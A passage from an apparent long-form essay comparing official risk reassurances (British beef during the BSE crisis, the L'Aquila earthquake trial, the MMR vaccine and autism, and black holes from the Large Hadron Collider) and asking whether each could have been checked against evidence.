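Officials repeatedly said there was no evidence that BSE could pass to people. Until the mid-1990s this was true, in the sense that doctors had not found anyone who had caught the disease, but the statement gave listeners almost no information about whether beef was safe.

Diseases in the same family as BSE develop very slowly. Kuru, which spread in Papua New Guinea when people ate the bodies of dead relatives at funerals, can take decades to appear. Infected cattle had entered the food supply in large numbers only in the 1980s. So if BSE would take ten years or more to make an infected person ill, a doctor in 1990 should have expected to see no cases whether or not it could infect people.

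Probability theory makes the point exact. To update an estimate on new evidence, we multiply the old odds by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(no cases yet, if BSE infects people) / P(no cases yet, if it does not)

Suppose someone in 1990 gave BSE one chance in ten of infecting people, which is odds of 1 to 9, before considering the lack of human cases. Four years without a known human case were almost certain whether or not BSE could infect people, so they left the odds at about 1 to 9 and were no reason to worry less. Thirty such years would have been reassuring. If a disease that infects people had only a 5 per cent chance of staying hidden that long, the odds would have fallen to 1 to 180.

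Laboratory tests could not fill the gap quickly. Nobody could feed infected brain to volunteers, so scientists exposed animals and waited, often for years. They commonly used mice, which are much less sensitive to BSE than cattle are. Small experiments can also miss substantial risks. If a laboratory feeds suspect tissue to 20 animals and none falls ill, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 14 per cent of such animals would. That result offers little reassurance about a food that tens of millions of people eat every week.

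The evidence that did emerge weakened the case that beef was safe. About 90 British cats eventually developed the disease, as did several kinds of antelope and big cat in zoos. In 1990 scientists infected a pig by injecting it with material from a diseased cow. None of this showed that people could catch BSE from beef, but BSE was infecting species that scrapie was not known to affect.

The BSE Inquiry's *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry* (2000) explains that the government disclosed these discoveries but failed to tell the public about any change in how likely officials thought it was that BSE could infect people. Newspaper readers learned about the cat and then heard the same assurance as before.

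The government had set up a way to find out if it was wrong. In May 1990, the month of Acheson's statement, a national surveillance unit in Edinburgh began looking for unusual cases of CJD, as the Southwood working party had recommended. Ministers could have made their reassurance checkable by telling people that the unit existed to catch a mistake in their judgement, and by promising to report at once if it found anything.

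### March 1996 and the deaths since

By March 1996 the unit had identified ten patients with a form of CJD that doctors had never described before. All were under 42, whereas ordinary CJD usually strikes people in their sixties, and their brains showed a distinctive pattern of damage. According to The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*, the first to die was Stephen Churchill, aged 19, in May 1995, seven months before Dorrell said he saw no conceivable risk.

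SEAC concluded that the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the offal ban of 1989, and Dorrell told Parliament this on 20 March. Experiments on mice the following year strongly supported the link.

The new disease is now called variant CJD. The National CJD Research and Surveillance Unit counts 178 deaths from it in the United Kingdom, the most recent in 2016. Three of these people caught it through blood transfusions. The count may rise, because a survey of stored appendix tissue suggested that about one in 2,000 people in Britain carries the abnormal protein associated with the disease, and nobody knows whether any of them will fall ill.

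These figures allow a rough check of what Calman says he meant. In a 1996 *British Medical Journal* article, he proposed fixed meanings for words about risk. "Negligible" meant below one in a million, and "minimal" meant between one in a million and one in 100,000. About 58 million people lived in the United Kingdom in the mid-1990s, so 178 deaths over the whole epidemic come to roughly one in 330,000, which is minimal. In 2000, the worst year, 28 people died, or about one in two million, which is negligible. Most of the victims probably caught the disease from food they ate before the offal ban, so the beef on sale when Calman spoke was probably even less dangerous.

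Calman was either right or not far wrong by his own scale, but he could not have known that. In 1997 a team of epidemiologists estimated that there could eventually be anywhere from 75 to 80,000 cases. If the true figure had been near the top of that range, officials could have defended the word "safe" with the same evidence.

The low total is also not much help in working out what the public took the assurances to mean. By the end of 1995, someone who heard that beef was safe could have understood at least four different things.

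| What "beef is safe" could mean | What would show it false | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eating beef carries no risk at all | One person who caught BSE from food | Variant CJD has killed 178 people, nearly all probably through food |
| The risk is acceptably low | More cases than a stated limit | Officials never stated a limit |
| Beef is safe if slaughterhouses remove the offal | Banned offal in meat passed as fit to eat | Vets found spinal cord on carcasses in 1995 |
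| People cannot catch BSE | Human cases, or strong laboratory evidence | SEAC judged it likely that people had caught it in March 1996 |

Calman meant "safe" in the second and third senses. According to the BSE Inquiry, some official statements conveyed the fourth, because they did not mention that safety depended on the precautions. The Inquiry said this impression contributed significantly to the public's feeling of betrayal.

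### The verdict of the Phillips inquiry

The inquiry published its 16-volume report on 26 October 2000. Many people expected it to find a cover-up, and it did criticize officials for keeping the epidemic quiet for six months after its discovery, according to The Independent. "After this there was no concealment of information," Phillips said.

The inquiry cleared the government of the main charge, that ministers and officials had lied about BSE. They believed the risk to people was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist over-reaction. The inquiry still called their campaign of reassurance a mistake. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized 'Mad Cow' Illness, Report Says* quotes the report's harsher word for the government's approach, "sedation".

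The inquiry also thought that the precautions were sensible, although the government had sometimes introduced them late and had not enforced them adequately. The ministry that told people not to worry had banned the most infectious parts of the cow more than six years before anyone identified a human case, and the ban very probably saved lives. Phillips complained that the public heard that beef was safe without always hearing that this was "because the potentially dangerous bits had been cut out". The government also did not tell people that some of them might have caught the disease from beef they ate before the ban, a risk that assurances about the beef now in the shops did not address.

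In *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, Farrar and Davis (2000) asked how much blame the scientists deserved. They quoted the inquiry's description of BSE as "a known hazard to cattle and an unknown hazard to humans", and attributed much of the delay before Dorrell's announcement to the difficulty of the science. That difficulty excuses officials for not knowing in 1990 whether BSE endangered humans, but not for sounding as though they knew. In a Commons debate (Hansard, 2001), a speaker reviewing the inquiry's criticisms complained that officials had maintained that the risk was remote and beef was safe without recognizing that any other view might be valid.

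*The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* notes that the inquiry also faulted both chief medical officers for the impression they had given. Because the public saw them primarily as doctors, they were best placed to correct a ministry that also had to look after farmers' interests.

The inquiry argued that trust depends on openness, which means admitting uncertainty. It thought officials should not play down a precaution just because the risk is unproved, and should trust the public to respond rationally. It also wanted advisory committees to publish their advice and the reasons for it.

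Officials could have followed most of this in May 1990 with what they already knew. They could have said they thought the risk was low but might be wrong, that safety depended on slaughterhouses removing the brain and spinal cord, and that doctors in Edinburgh were watching for unusual cases of CJD. Beef sales might have fallen further that summer, and some farmers would have suffered for a danger that turned out to be small, so the government had some reason to fear a scare. But the scare came anyway in 1996, when the European Union banned British beef exports worldwide within a week of the announcement.

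### New institutions

The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both farmers' prosperity and consumers' health. By the time Phillips reported, the government had moved food safety to the new Food Standards Agency, which opened in April 2000. The agency deals with Parliament through health ministers, and the law lets it publish the advice it gives them, so ministers who overstate the evidence can no longer easily keep the original wording private.

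The agency soon faced a question much like the one in 1990. Scientists feared that BSE might have spread to sheep through the same feed that infected cattle, and that it could be mistaken for scrapie. The agency told the public that this was a theoretical risk, that nobody had found BSE in the national flock, and that it was not advising people to stop eating lamb. This gave people who wanted to avoid even a theoretical risk enough information to do so.

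The inquiry's report led to other changes. On the day it came out, the government announced a compensation fund for victims of variant CJD and their families. Just Food, a trade news service, counted 167 recommendations in the report and noted its criticism of the slow system for appointing expert committees. The government later issued a code of practice for its scientific advisory committees, and SEAC began to hold meetings in public. The government closed SEAC in 2011, when BSE had almost disappeared from British cattle, and gave its remaining work to another committee.

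The inquiry's lessons got their first test in February 2001, four months after its report, when foot and mouth disease broke out. The disease is highly contagious among livestock but rarely affects people. In June the government abolished the agriculture ministry and gave most of its duties to a new department for the environment, food and rural affairs. That September Ferguson-Smith told a science festival in Glasgow that the task force handling the outbreak had overlooked the inquiry's recommendations. According to Just Food, he feared the £26 million report would end up as a "doorstop", because "it is too much to read and no one pays much attention to it".

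## What were the people of L'Aquila told before the 2009 earthquake?

L'Aquila is a medieval city in the Apennines of central Italy. Earthquakes have severely damaged it at least five times since 1300, according to EERI's *Special Earthquake Report* (2009), and the one in 1703 razed it. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people in the city and the villages around it. About 65,000 of the city's 72,000 inhabitants had to leave their homes.

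Six days before the earthquake, a senior official said on television that there was no danger. The official gave a physical reason that a schoolteacher could have tested with a calculator. The British officials who called beef safe, by contrast, never explained how anyone could check that claim.

### The swarm and the telephone call

Small earthquakes began around L'Aquila in the autumn of 2008. Seismologists call a long series of shocks of similar size a swarm. By March 2009 residents were feeling more than 100 tremors a month, and cracks were appearing in their buildings. Drawing on interviews and over 1,100 pages of court rulings, Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) write in *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* that the city had no civil protection plan, although experts had known for at least 20 years that many of its buildings were weak.

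Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, added to the alarm by claiming he could predict earthquakes from radon, a gas that seeps out of the ground. Seismologists did not believe him. Other people drove around the city with loudspeakers, pretending to be from civil protection and announcing that a big shock was coming.

On 30 March the regional civil protection office tried to end the rumours by announcing that it foresaw no further shocks "of any intensity". A shock of magnitude 4.1, the strongest so far, hit the city that afternoon.

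Guido Bertolaso, head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, telephoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for the office, in a call transcribed in the trial court's judgment (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012). He told her that her staff must never say such a thing, because an earthquake might follow two hours later. He said he was sending Italy's leading earthquake experts to L'Aquila for what was "more a media operation", meant to calm people. He also told her the experts would say that a hundred magnitude-four shocks were better than silence, because they release energy and "there will never be" the shock that does harm.

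Bertolaso scolded the region for ruling out an earthquake, then ruled one out a minute later. In court, he said that by "media operation" he had meant giving the public serious information to counter the rumours and the region's announcement.

### An interview before the meeting

The experts belonged to the Major Risks Commission, a panel that advises the government on disasters. Bertolaso's department announced that they would meet in L'Aquila on 31 March to give residents all the information scientists had about the tremors. Claudio Eva, a seismologist from Genoa, was surprised to hear of the meeting. He asked the official who rang him why they were going to L'Aquila for a magnitude 4 earthquake, and she told him there were some disputes in the area.

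Bertolaso sent his deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis, who managed emergency operations and was not a seismologist. De Bernardinis gave an interview to TV Uno, a local station, outside the regional government building. The journalist began by saying he would not ask De Bernardinis for the miracle of reassuring people, since nobody could.

De Bernardinis said that seismic swarms were normal in such an area, that people should stay alert without being anxious, and that scientists would now assess this one. He then said there was no danger. The scientific community "keeps confirming to me", he said, that the situation was favourable because the ground was continuously discharging energy. The journalist suggested a glass of local wine in the meantime, and De Bernardinis agreed and said it should be a Montepulciano.

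De Bernardinis gave this interview before the commission met, though many people later took it for the commission's conclusion. The Tribunale di L'Aquila found that he gave it a few minutes before the meeting began. He spoke of the scientists' assessment as still to come, and a press officer who was with him confirmed the timing in court. The seismologist Max Wyss puts the interview an hour before the meeting. A press conference followed the meeting, but according to Imperiale and Vanclay, local and national media broadcast the earlier interview instead.

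### What the seismologists said

The meeting lasted an hour, and nobody recorded it. Lorella Salvatori, a geologist in Bertolaso's department, took notes and typed them up the next day. The scientists signed a shorter set of official minutes on 6 April, hours after the earthquake. Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, reported that Enzo Boschi, who headed the national institute of geophysics, later called these minutes irrelevant because they were signed after the earthquake. In court, though, he agreed that the two documents together gave a fairly good idea of the discussion.

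According to Salvatori's notes, Boschi thought a shock like the one in 1703 was unlikely in the short term, though he could not rule it out absolutely. He said strong earthquakes return only every 2,000 to 3,000 years. The city has suffered severe damage about every 140 years, which is compatible with Boschi's figure if his interval applies to a single fault and the city lies near several. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said that shocks in a swarm tend to be of similar size and were very unlikely to get stronger. He added that this swarm "announces nothing", but that it drew attention to an area where a big earthquake would come sooner or later. Eva pointed out that nobody could say there would be no earthquake.

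Boschi had called an earthquake like the one in 1703 unlikely, and strictly speaking, none occurred. The 1703 earthquake had a magnitude of about 6.7, and the one in 2009 released roughly a quarter as much energy. But his comparison did not address the danger from smaller earthquakes, and the 2009 earthquake killed 309 people.

Witnesses disagreed about whether the seismologists even discussed the idea that small shocks discharge energy, let alone endorsed it. According to Salvatori's notes, Barberi said he had heard Bertolaso tell the press that frequent shocks discharge energy and make a strong one less likely, and asked the others what they could say about this. Eva spoke next and did not answer directly. Stati remembered an expert saying that the small shocks were releasing energy, and nobody objecting. Barberi thought he had probably raised the idea, somewhat ironically, but denied ever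 supporting it. Giulio Selvaggi, director of the national earthquake centre, was certain he had not heard it and said he would have jumped out of his chair if he had. The notes suggest that the scientists had a chance to correct a mistake by the head of civil protection and did not.

One seismologist in the room disagreed with the general view. Christian Del Pinto, who worked for civil protection in the neighbouring region of Molise and had come only to listen, objected to calling the swarm "normal". He explained in court that swarms are common in such areas, but 30 earthquakes in a few hours where there is usually one every three days is an anomaly, and when that happened in Molise he got his boss out of bed. He also objected to the idea that the shocks would stay about the same size. A week earlier, the experts could have said the same about a swarm whose strongest shock had been magnitude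 2.8, and then a 4.1 struck. He telephoned his boss and asked how anyone could know whether a magnitude 5 would come the next week.

Barberi gave his own television interview after the meeting. He said, accurately, that swarms very rarely turn into something worse but that no one could exclude a stronger shock. He spent more of the interview accusing people who claim to predict earthquakes of talking nonsense and frightening the public. Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* (2013) suggests that the experts were so intent on discrediting Giuliani that they turned a question about probability into one about whether anyone can predict earthquakes. If so, this was boundary-work in Gieryn's sense, and although the scientists were right about Giuliani, residents wanted to know whether to sleep at home.

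### Testing the discharge of energy

The energy an earthquake releases is proportional to 10 raised to the power of 1.5 times its magnitude. Each whole unit of magnitude therefore means about 32 times as much energy. To find how many small shocks it takes to release as much energy as one large earthquake, we only need the difference between their magnitudes:

N = 10^(1.5 × (M_large − M_small))

It would take about 2,000 shocks of magnitude 4.1 to release as much energy as one earthquake of magnitude 6.3, and far more if the shocks were smaller. The magnitudes differ by 2.2, and each unit of magnitude multiplies the energy by 10^1.5, so the ratio is 10^3.3.

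| Magnitude of each small shock | Shocks needed to match one of 6.3 |
|---|---|
| 4.1 (the strongest before 31 March) | about 2,000 |
| 3.5 (the strongest aftershock on 30 March) | about 16,000 |
| 2.7 (the strongest before 30 March, according to the official minutes) | about 250,000 |

By the time De Bernardinis spoke, L'Aquila had felt one shock of magnitude 4.1. Even counting the 3.5 and a generous 200 more shocks of magnitude 2.7, the swarm had released a little over a thousandth of the energy of the earthquake that followed on 6 April. Bertolaso's hundred shocks of magnitude 4 would have released about as much energy as a single earthquake of magnitude 5.3, or less than 4 per cent of the energy released on 6 April.

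The magnitudes 4.1 and 6.3 may come from different scales, since seismologists use more than one. The prosecutors also gave the main earthquake's magnitude as 5.8 on the local scale. With that figure, the formula still gives about 350 shocks of magnitude 4.1.

This arithmetic shows that the swarm could not have discharged the energy of a large earthquake, but not whether it made one more likely.

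### How much more likely was a large earthquake?

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked Italian and foreign geoscientists what anyone can know about earthquakes in advance. Their report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting for Civil Protection, 2009), distinguishes a prediction, which is a claim that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place, period and range of magnitude, from a forecast, which gives the probability that one will. The commission found no reliable way to predict large earthquakes, and no convincing evidence that radon or anything else had given warning at L'Aquila.

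By this definition, when De Bernardinis said "there is no danger", he was predicting that there would be no earthquake. Like Giuliani, who predicted that there would be one, he was doing what Barberi told viewers nobody could do.

Forecasts are possible because earthquakes cluster. One shock can trigger others, and the chance of this rises with the size of the first shock and falls over time, in much the same pattern almost everywhere. So a swarm is a reason to think a large earthquake is more likely, and De Bernardinis was wrong about the direction of the change in risk as well as its size.

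Times Higher Education reports a later calculation that the swarm had raised the short-term probability of a strong earthquake about a hundredfold, to around 0.1 per cent. The article does not give the exact period or magnitude, so the figure is only a rough guide. The international commission also says that short-term probabilities can change by orders of magnitude and still stay low.

If a thousand towns had swarms like this one, about 999 of them would have no strong earthquake in the period. People would soon stop listening to a mayor who evacuated the town for every swarm, and nobody has argued that L'Aquila should have been evacuated. If we assume that a strong earthquake would kill about 300 people, a one-in-a-thousand chance means 0.3 expected deaths, which hardly justifies moving 72,000 people out of their homes for weeks.

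The calculation is different for one family. The chance of a strong earthquake over a few months at most was about three times the annual chance of failure that the Dutch standard accepts for an old bridge. Not every house collapses in a strong earthquake, but people in an old stone building who had just felt a sharp shock could sensibly spend a night in the car.

The commission may not have been able to give this figure on 31 March. Californian forecasters were updating short-term probabilities every hour in 2009, but Italian methods were still under development and no country had a national procedure for using them. The scientists could still have said that the danger was higher than usual but remained small. They said "unlikely", which was true, but did not mention the increase. Like the Southwood working party on BSE, they gave no figure.

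De Bernardinis made a different kind of mistake, because energy and magnitude are measurable and his claim about the discharge of energy was false. He may well have believed it, since his boss was saying the same thing. Nobody could have shown in May 1990 that British beef was unsafe, but any of the seismologists in the building could have refuted De Bernardinis's claim that evening if they had heard the interview and thought it was their job to reply. Times Higher Education notes that none of the commission's scientists corrected what officials said in their name during the following week.

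### Did the words keep people indoors?

Many families in L'Aquila habitually went outside after a noticeable shock and stayed out for the night. Shocks of about magnitude 3.0 and 3.7 hit the city in the hours before the earthquake. The prosecution argued that some of the dead would have left their homes if experts and officials had not reassured them. In the indictment, prosecutors named 37 people who died and five who were injured, and claimed that they had stayed inside solely because of what the defendants had done. Times Higher Education reports that the prosecution made this argument for at least 29 victims, about a tenth of the dead.

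The main evidence came from Antonello Ciccozzi, an anthropologist at the University of L'Aquila, who analysed what witnesses had told the court. He found that people remembered certain phrases, above all the "discharge of energy". Their parents had taught them to leave the house after a moderate shock, but because of this phrase, each shock now seemed to mean that the ground had a little less energy left. In Ciccozzi's view, the official message had interfered with a local "earthquake culture" that had protected people for generations.

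This is plausible, and it would explain why a false mechanism did more harm than a vague word might have. Someone who hears only "no danger" may still be frightened by the next tremor, while someone who believes that tremors discharge energy can find it comforting.

The judge, Marco Billi, tested the theory separately for each victim. According to Scotti's *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial*, he asked how the person had behaved in earlier shocks, whether they knew what had come out of the meeting, and how they behaved afterwards. He excluded victims who had stayed indoors for other reasons and those whom caution would not have saved. One elderly woman was too frail to spend nights outdoors and used to sleep near the door instead, but her roof fell in too fast for that to help.

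Even so, the evidence has serious weaknesses. The victims were dead, so the court relied on relatives and friends, who were recalling conversations from more than two years earlier and knew what had happened since. Many of the relatives were also seeking damages. I don't doubt their sincerity, but people who have lost a child naturally look for the moment when things could have gone differently. The victims may also have stayed indoors for other reasons. The mayor had told television viewers that there should be no risk to the structure of buildings, and several nights outdoors in early spring are tiring. A researcher would want to know whether people who had seen the interview were less likely to go outside that night than similar people who had not, but nobody at the trial had that comparison.

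According to Crispi's *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale* (2018), the trial court applied a theory from social science about how shared ideas shape behaviour to this problem, while the appeal court used rules of common experience. An official had told the city before the earthquake that there was no danger. Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* reports that a civil appeal court more recently cleared the prime minister's office of responsibility for the deaths of seven students and upheld a ruling that they had been incautious to stay indoors.

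### The trial

A local lawyer filed a complaint in August 2009, and the trial opened in September 2011. The seven defendants were De Bernardinis, Barberi, Boschi, Eva, Selvaggi and two engineers, Gian Michele Calvi and Mauro Dolce. On 22 October 2012 Billi convicted all of them of manslaughter and causing injury and sentenced each to six years in prison. He called their risk assessment "too approximate, generic and ineffective".

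On 10 November 2014 the appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, upheld this outcome a year later.

| Question | Trial court, 2012 | Appeal court, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Was it an official meeting of the commission? | Yes, and everyone there knew its public role | No, too few members came and the department had not called it in the usual way |
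| Was the assessment adequate? | No, it ignored weak buildings and the people living in them | Yes, the experts described the swarm correctly |
| Who answered for what the public heard? | All seven, who should have corrected misleading statements | The Civil Protection Department alone |

The commission's rules required at least ten members to attend, but only four had come. In a statement quoted in a document of the Camera dei deputati, the lower house of Italy's parliament, Boschi said that De Bernardinis had suddenly ended the discussion at 19:30, before the experts had agreed on anything. A press conference was due to start.

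Prosecutors later tried Bertolaso too, over the "media operation". The court acquitted him fully, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Only De Bernardinis, who had repeated on television what Bertolaso said on the telephone, remained convicted over the reassurance. After the appeal ruling, a lawyer for the victims' families called him the only scapegoat.

### Science on trial, or careless reassurance?

The convictions shocked scientists around the world. Robert May, a former president of the Royal Society, said the verdict might have been understandable in the Dark Ages, alongside the persecution of Galileo. Many commentators believed Italy was jailing seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake.

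Billi convicted the defendants for assessing the risk badly and for giving residents the impression that a strong shock was not coming. They were not charged with failing to predict the earthquake, which Billi said nobody could have done. Scotti stresses Billi's point that if science cannot predict earthquakes, it cannot predict their absence either.

The scientists' defenders had better arguments than the comparison with Galileo. Wyss (2013), in *Lessons from the conviction of the L'Aquila seven*, points out that Selvaggi did not belong to the commission and had come only to present data. He adds that one of the engineers had no duty to know about the probability of earthquakes, and that two of the seismologists had not been asked to speak to the public. Wyss blames officials who set out to calm the population and let someone who misunderstood seismology speak for the field. After his acquittal,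 Boschi told *la Repubblica* that scientists had been used and that he would not have reassured people (Caporale (2014), in *Noi scienziati siamo stati usati io la gente non l'avrei rassicurata*).

Imperiale and Vanclay are much harder on the experts, calling the meeting a political stunt and accusing some of the scientists of callousness and sycophancy. Their best evidence is that Barberi and Dolce each telephoned Bertolaso that night and told him the meeting had gone "as instructed". The calls look bad for those two, one of whom worked for Bertolaso's department, but they do not show that Boschi, Eva or Selvaggi knew of any instructions. The appeal court found no proof that the scientists even knew the department planned a public statement.

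The final rulings fit the evidence fairly well, because the experts' statements were mostly true but incomplete, and the sentence residents remembered came from an official who spoke before hearing from them. The rulings are harder to defend as a model for future cases. If scientists answer only for the advice they give in meetings, and officials answer for what the public hears, someone still has to check that the public message matches the advice.

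### What changed in Italy

The international commission recommended that the Civil Protection Department keep the public informed of earthquake probabilities, in quiet times as well as during a swarm. People would then get used to seeing the numbers rise and fall, as they do with weather forecasts. The commission also wanted the department to decide in advance what probability would trigger each precaution. Residents could then check the department's reassurances for themselves.

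In 2012, during the trial, the government changed the law that defines the duties of civil protection. The old text required "prediction" of risks without making clear what that meant for disasters nobody can predict. The new text requires probable risk scenarios and, where possible, warning and monitoring. Scotti thinks the trial would probably not have ended in a manslaughter conviction under the new wording.

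The department also reorganized the Major Risks Commission. In *Italian Geologist Reflects on Tragedy of 2009 Earthquake* (Pasotti, 2014), the geologist Gianluca Valensise said that responsibilities were now clearer and that the response to another such earthquake would be different. But he said Italian scientists had never had formal training in communicating about natural hazards. Five years after the earthquake, he said, many of them were so distressed by the trial that they tended to share critical information only among themselves.

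## Which reassurances could be checked, and which of them held?

People still write about British beef and L'Aquila because the reassurances failed. If a town feels tremors for six months, hears that there is no danger and then has no earthquake, nobody holds a public inquiry. Most reassurances probably hold, because most of the dangers they concern are unlikely to begin with.

Anyone who studies only failed reassurances can draw the wrong lesson about vagueness. Suppose officials give 1,000 reassurances, 900 of them vague, and 1 per cent fail whether they are vague or not. Nine of the ten failures will then involve a vague reassurance. A researcher who reads only the inquiry reports on those ten might conclude that vagueness makes reassurances more likely to fail, although in this example it makes no difference. To test that conclusion, the researcher would also need to know how many vague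 reassurances held, but nobody keeps a list of them.

The four cases below can't replace that list. People remember them because of the disputes they caused, so they don't show how often reassurances fail. They do allow a comparison between reassurances that had a criterion and those that lacked an agreed one.

| Reassurance | What would show it false | Main evidence | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
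| The MMR vaccine does not cause autism | More autism among vaccinated children than among similar unvaccinated ones | Health records of about 1.2 million Danish children | Held |
| The Large Hadron Collider cannot destroy the Earth | Signs that cosmic rays destroy planets or stars | Astronomy, mostly from before the collider started | Held |
| Genetically modified food is as safe as ordinary food | Disputed | Chemical comparisons, some safety tests, disease statistics | No known harm |
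| The air in Lower Manhattan is safe to breathe | Never stated | Mainly asbestos samples | Depends on what "safe" covered |

### The MMR vaccine

The fear that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism comes largely from a 1998 report on 12 children, which *The Lancet* later retracted. Health officials told parents the vaccine was safe, at first on thin evidence. In *A Population-Based Study of Measles, Mumps, and Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2002), Madsen, Hviid and colleagues judged that no earlier study had been large enough to detect a link.

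If the MMR vaccine caused autism, researchers could expect vaccinated children to be diagnosed more often than similar unvaccinated children. Denmark gives every resident an identification number, which let Madsen and colleagues link vaccination records to psychiatric diagnoses without relying on parents' memories. They followed 537,303 children born from 1991 to 1998, of whom 82 per cent had been vaccinated. After adjusting for differences such as birth weight and the mother's education, they put the relative risk of autistic disorder at 0.92, meaning that vaccinated children were slightly less likely to have it. The 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.68 to 1.24, so the data were still compatible with an increase of up to 24 per cent.

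They also checked their measure. A child psychiatrist read the medical records of 40 children registered with autistic disorder and confirmed the diagnosis in 37. The other three had related conditions.

Critics replied that the vaccine might harm only susceptible children, or might trigger autism soon after the injection. Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019) tested both ideas in *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, using data on another 657,461 Danish children, 6,517 of whom had an autism diagnosis. The overall ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.85 to 1.02. The largest increase compatible with the data therefore fell from 24 per cent to 2 per cent. At Danish rates, a 2 per cent increase means two or three extra diagnoses a year among 100,000 children. Diagnoses did not cluster in any period after vaccination.

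The evidence on susceptible children is weaker. For children with an autistic sibling, the ratio was 1.15 (interval 0.71 to 1.87), so this comparison alone cannot rule out a substantial increase. Hviid and colleagues found no increase among children with other risk factors for autism.

Parents who notice early signs of autism may also put off the vaccine. That would raise the autism rate among unvaccinated children and could hide a small harm. A team led by Todd Burstain of UW Medicine designed a study of more than 2.5 million children partly to address this timing problem. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* that they too found no increased risk after vaccination before age two.

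Passing these tests did not protect the claim from politics. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website on 19 November 2025. The new text, quoted by Good Morning America, called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", because studies "have not ruled out the possibility". No study can rule out every small effect, whether of vaccines or of a common food such as bread, so the agency had replaced a testable criterion with one that no study could meet.

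In August 2026 President Trump signed an order that called for splitting the MMR vaccine into separate injections. His health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said a recent study strongly supported the idea. McDonald (2026), in *RFK Jr. Falsely Claims New Evidence Supports Splitting MMR Vaccine*, found no sign of a credible study that did. Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence of a link between vaccines and autism.

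### The Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Before it started, some people feared it might create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN, the laboratory that runs it, asked five physicists to review the danger. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), Ellis, Giudice and colleagues found "no basis for any conceivable threat".

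Their main argument was that nature had already run the experiment:

1. Cosmic rays are particles from space that constantly strike the Earth. One with an energy of at least 10^17 electronvolts produces a collision as energetic as any in the LHC.
2. About 5 × 10^−14 such rays hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth has about 5 × 10^18 square centimetres of surface and is 4.5 billion years old, so more than 3 × 10^22 have hit it.
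3. The physicists expected about 10^17 collisions in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its planned lifetime.
4. The Earth has therefore survived the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes. The Sun, with 10,000 times the surface, has survived about a billion.

Ellis and colleagues discussed a gap in this argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the LHC could be slow enough to stay. They answered that even a fast black hole would stop inside the Earth or the Sun if it were electrically charged. A neutral one might not, but it would stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are far denser, and old stars of both kinds still exist. They also expected any tiny black hole to evaporate almost at once, although physicists had never observed this directly.

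Outsiders could test these steps before anyone switched the machine on, by measuring cosmic rays or the ages of stars. Ellis and colleagues relied on a longer paper by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano for the argument about stars. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, that argument depended on eight particular white dwarfs.

That autumn Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, raised a more general objection. A calculation gives the probability of a disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for a sound argument, the full probability is:

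P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed. If the chance of disaster given a flawed argument is also one in a thousand, the possibility of a mistake adds a risk of one in a million. The real risk is then about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from that possibility.

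Ord and colleagues had reason to think that one in a thousand was generous. One analysis of medical journals suggested that editors would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best. Physicists had also made a mistake in the safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, which relied partly on the Earth's survival. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone who can look at the evidence must live on a planet that survived, even if most planets do not. They corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion a year, but by then the collider had been running for five years.

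"Probing the Improbable" considers the risk that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster that killed everyone on Earth. It supposes that a society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the collider. With 6.5 billion people on Earth and a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to stay within that limit. The paper finds no good argument for a figure that low and calls for more analysis.

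I think Ord and colleagues have the right formula but apply it too pessimistically. A flaw in a proof that something is safe does not make it dangerous. The disaster would still need tiny black holes to form, fail to evaporate and grow quickly, and each step would require physics nobody has seen. Ord and colleagues agreed that independent arguments reduce the risk of relying on any one, and they praised Giddings and Mangano for using three.

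Their criticism does apply to some of the language used about the LHC. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". *The Black Hole Case* recounts that CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the safety review "proof". Physicists published no odds of a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), though Mangano mentioned a probability below 10^−40 in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that number as an estimate of the whole risk.

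The LHC produced its first collisions in 2009 and has not destroyed the Earth. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this adds little evidence that the collisions are safe, because nobody would have survived to record a disaster. The best evidence for the reassurance is still the argument that people could check in 2008.

### Genetically modified food

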